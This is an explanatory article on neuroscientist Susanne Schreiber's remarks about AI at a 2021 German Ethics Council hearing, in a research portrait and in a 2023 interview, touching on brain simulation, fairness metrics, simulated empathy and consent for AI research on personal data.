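Schreiber spoke once, after a talk by Stefan Remy, a doctor and neurobiologist who directs the Leibniz Institute for Neurobiology in Magdeburg. She asked what he thought of strong AI, which usually means AI with the full range of human mental abilities. She said none of them knew whether or when it would come, but asked if he saw any fundamental reason why it should be impossible.

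She then asked him to suppose that scientists knew the brain exactly and could rebuild it in a computer program, including the processes inside each cell and the neuromodulators, substances such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond. She asked whether such a program could reproduce human abilities, or whether he, as a neurobiologist, would say that even this would not be enough.

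Schreiber's imaginary copy contains much more than a wiring diagram, as one might expect given her group's research on what single cells contribute to a network. She also sets aside every practical obstacle, including some large ones Remy had just described. The newest probes could record up to 10,000 of the human brain's 86 billion neurons at once. He had drawn a large blue circle to represent the knowledge needed to read and change memories in a targeted way, and a small white dot inside it to represent current knowledge.

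Better probes and more research can reduce obstacles like these, but a limit in principle would remain regardless of the time and money spent. Ulrike von Luxburg, a machine learning theorist at the University of Tübingen, had given an example of such a limit earlier that morning. She discussed COMPAS, a program used in the United States to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime, and pointed out that different definitions of fairness can be incompatible.

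In an invented example, two groups have 100 people each, and 50 in the first and 20 in the second would reoffend. A program flags 50 people in the first group, 30 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 12 of them correctly. It treats the groups equally by two measures, since in both groups 60 per cent of its warnings are right and it catches 60 per cent of those who would reoffend. But it also wrongly flags 40 per cent of the people who would not reoffend in the first group (20 of 50) and only 10 per cent in the second (8 of 80). As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, no program can make all three percentages equal across the groups, so someone has to choose which kind of fairness matters most.

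Schreiber asked whether strong AI faces a barrier of that sort or whether people just lack the knowledge and tools to build it. Remy saw no such barrier. He said the white dot should be even smaller and that brain researchers did not understand neuromodulation at all, but he believed models could one day mirror the brain's activity one to one. The models would also need experience, so scientists would have to simulate a human upbringing, with everything a person sees, hears and learns. The result could then be strong AI. He didn't expect this quickly, so he didn't consider the question very important yet.

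Later in the hearing, the Council member Hans-Ulrich Demuth doubted that a computer could simulate the many molecules that keep a brain stable and let it change. Remy agreed that the complexity was overwhelming but thought the task possible, because a model needs only the components essential to its function. Such a model would be easier to build than the complete copy Schreiber had asked about, provided that someone can identify the essential components. Her group's fly study suggests that these could be hard to predict, since a seemingly minor change in potassium channels made the model neurons fire together.

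The only claim Schreiber herself made about strong AI was that nobody knew whether or when it would come. Remy's answer is not evidence of her view, because she offered him both yes and no as possible answers and the transcript contains no comment from her on his reply. She also said she was taking up an earlier question from the hearing, a similar one that Alena Buyx, then the Council's chair, had asked another speaker.

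### What the speakers meant by strong AI

Buyx had put her question to Tanja Schultz, a computer scientist at the University of Bremen who develops speech recognition systems. Schultz believed, and sometimes feared, that strong AI was possible. She said that scientists on average expected it to take 20 to 40 years, which would mean between 2041 and 2061. She thought it was still some way off partly because machines needed far more data than people. She said Google trained speech recognition on 100,000 hours of recordings, an amount a person would take about 20 years to hear.

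Von Luxburg saw no intelligence in the AI systems of 2021. She explained that a learning algorithm searches a large set of mathematical functions for one that fits its training data. People credit the machine with intelligence when the result surprises them, such as when a computer makes a brilliant move that an expert at the board game Go did not expect. She preferred to discuss existing problems, such as biased data and decisions that nobody could explain.

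She was right that surprise is poor evidence of intelligence, but knowing that a system works by searching is not enough to determine what the search can achieve. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that an AI system had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, enough for a gold-medal score. If intelligence means the ability to solve hard problems, von Luxburg's verdict no longer fits the best systems, and the 20 to 40 years that Schultz mentioned seem long.

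The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, then a fellow vice-chair of Schreiber's, complained that people used "strong AI" for two different ideas. Some mean software that combines more and more functions until it can simulate nearly everything a person does, and he shared the experts' optimism about that. Others mean software with a mental life that literally recognises things, feels emotions and empathises with people. He thought a system could simulate empathy perfectly without having any.

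Schultz asked whether training a system to make its users feel as well as possible wouldn't be close to empathy. Nida-Rümelin answered that it might be only a simulation, and she agreed. Von Luxburg added that Facebook was already doing something similar by using the time people spend on its site as a rough measure of their satisfaction.

Behaviour can also mislead in the other direction. Nida-Rümelin mentioned an imaginary "super-Spartan" who can be in pain but never shows it. Matthias Bethge, a Tübingen researcher in neuroscience and AI, wanted to keep intelligence and consciousness separate. He described intelligence as the ability to process information and build models of the world, which a system could have without being conscious. He said consciousness mattered for ethics, for example in deciding whether people may make a machine work for them all the time.

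Schreiber's test case is a program that reproduces every process in a brain. Anyone who relies on the difference between simulating a mind and having one must explain what such a program lacks, which is difficult. Some philosophers would say it lacks nothing, because they think a mind depends on how its processes are organised and not on what carries them out. Others think the biological material itself matters. They disagree about whether a simulated mind would be like a simulated storm, which makes nobody wet, or like a simulated pocket calculator, which really does add.

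When the discussion reached this point, Remy said that a full model of the brain would still be a simulation. His earlier yes to Schreiber is therefore best understood as a claim about what the program could do. Her question fits this reading, since she asked about human abilities and did not mention feelings or consciousness. She spoke before Nida-Rümelin drew his distinction and did not return to the subject during the hearing.

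### Real neurons and artificial networks

Schreiber compared AI with her own research in the Einstein Foundation's first-person portrait *Moody Nerve Cells*, written down by Mirco Lomoth. She said that current models of neural networks, "especially AI models", include only which cells connect to which and leave out the cells' "personalities", which she was convinced matter too. The portrait is undated but probably comes from the early 2020s, because it describes brain-slice measurements very like those her group published in 2022.

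This is a simplified but broadly fair description of AI. In a typical artificial neural network, each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes the total through a simple function. Training changes the weights but usually not the function, which is often identical for thousands of units. A real neuron's response also depends on timing and on what the cell has just done, because of its ion channels.

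Schreiber's claim was about how networks of nerve cells compute, and it doesn't imply that AI needs more realistic neurons. Engineers can often get a complicated response by combining many simple units, and today's most capable systems do without ion channels. She said her group's models were also meant to help optimise artificial networks, because microchips modelled on neural networks, like brains, have to save energy, use the available space well and work at different temperatures.

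As an example from biology, Schreiber described a network of around 100 cells that grasshoppers use to process sounds and recognise the song of a mate. Like the part of the human brain that handles hearing, it uses as little electrical activity as possible, which saves energy. If evolution has kept the same solution in such different animals, engineers have some reason to try it, although chips and cells have different materials and constraints. Schreiber did not describe a chip that already used her group's results.

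In its introduction to the portrait, the foundation goes a little further and says that Schreiber hopes to bring about advances in AI. In her own part of the text, she spoke of helping to optimise artificial networks and said that biological and artificial intelligence could benefit much more from each other in the future.

### Her example of an ethical conflict

In October 2023, seven months after the Council published its Opinion on AI, Schreiber gave an interview to Humboldt-Universität for the award of the Caroline von Humboldt Professorship. Asked what mattered to her as vice-chair of the Council, she said that scientific research moves society forward but that every technical innovation also brings ethical conflicts, and she chose AI when asked for an example.

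Her answer, five short sentences in the Bernstein Network's English translation, began with her own work. She said that her group also used AI and machine learning and that neuroscientists were "very close to it". Remy had explained why at the 2021 hearing. His field no longer lacks data, he said, but has trouble interpreting them, and nobody can find the patterns in the activity of thousands of neurons without machine learning.

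She added that AI offered great opportunities, but that people also had to minimise the risks "in the process of its development". In English, this could mean minimising only the risks that arise during development, or minimising all of AI's risks while it is being developed. The second reading seems more natural, since most people who worry about AI also worry about finished systems. Schreiber named no particular risk and did not say who should reduce it, so people worried about biased medical software and people worried about losing control of much more powerful systems could both agree with her.

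Finally, she wanted society to be broadly informed about the "light and dark sides" of AI and to understand what it is about. At the hearing, von Luxburg had asked for regulation as well as openness, because people in Tübingen kept telling her how uneasy they were about AI and she thought winning back their trust would take both. Schreiber took no position on regulation in her answer.

In the hearing, the portrait and the interview, Schreiber doesn't discuss whether AI could cause human extinction or whether developers should pause, and she takes no position on a specific law. Her only remark about timing was in 2021, when she said that nobody knew. Nobody asked her about these subjects on those occasions, so her silence doesn't show that she considers them unimportant. She may have discussed them elsewhere, for instance on German radio or in a podcast. The Council's joint Opinion doesn't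 establish her views on them either, since members may disagree about matters it leaves out.

The German Ethics Council's profile of Schreiber lists AI as part of her work there but doesn't give her views on it. Journalists who want a Council member's opinion on AI have more obvious people to ask, such as Judith Simon, who led the work on the 2023 Opinion, and Aldo Faisal, a member since 2024. In the Council's 2024 leaflet, Faisal introduced himself as its first computer scientist and engineer, and wrote that AI was advancing so fast that people tended to react to it instead of helping to shape it.

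### Two discussions about data

Organisers have announced Schreiber as a speaker at two events on AI and personal data, but the announcements do not include her views on the subject.

ECN Berlin, the city's Einstein Center for Neurosciences, advertised a panel with Schreiber in Berlin and online but didn't give the year. It dates from 2023 or later, because the main speaker, Yves Moreau, is listed as that year's winner of the Einstein Foundation's individual award. After his talk on ethical standards for AI that collects and analyses personal data, he was to join Schreiber and the data scientist Helena Mihaljević in a discussion led by the law professor Philipp Hacker. They were to discuss what scientists, politicians and the public needed to learn about the subject, who should teach them, and which concrete standards people should agree on. In her 2023 interview, Schreiber had left open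 who should inform the public.

The other event was a session at the 2025 EBRAINS summit. According to EBRAINS's *Ethics Dialogue* (2025), Schreiber and Hervé Chneiweiss were to present their views on data privacy, consent and the role of AI in research, and then discuss them with the audience. Chneiweiss is a neurologist and neuroscientist who chairs the ethics committee of Inserm, the French medical research institute, and used to chair UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee.

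Consent is difficult in AI research because people normally agree to uses of their data that a researcher can explain beforehand. At the 2021 hearing, Schultz gave an example of what AI may later reveal. Her team had worked with interviews of more than a thousand people, recorded over 20 years. Some of the speakers had since developed dementia, and the team found changes in their speech ten years before the illness began. Someone who agreed to a recorded conversation two decades ago could hardly have known that it might reveal this. Researchers could ask for permission again before each new analysis, but by then some speakers would have died and others might no longer be able to decide because of their dementia.
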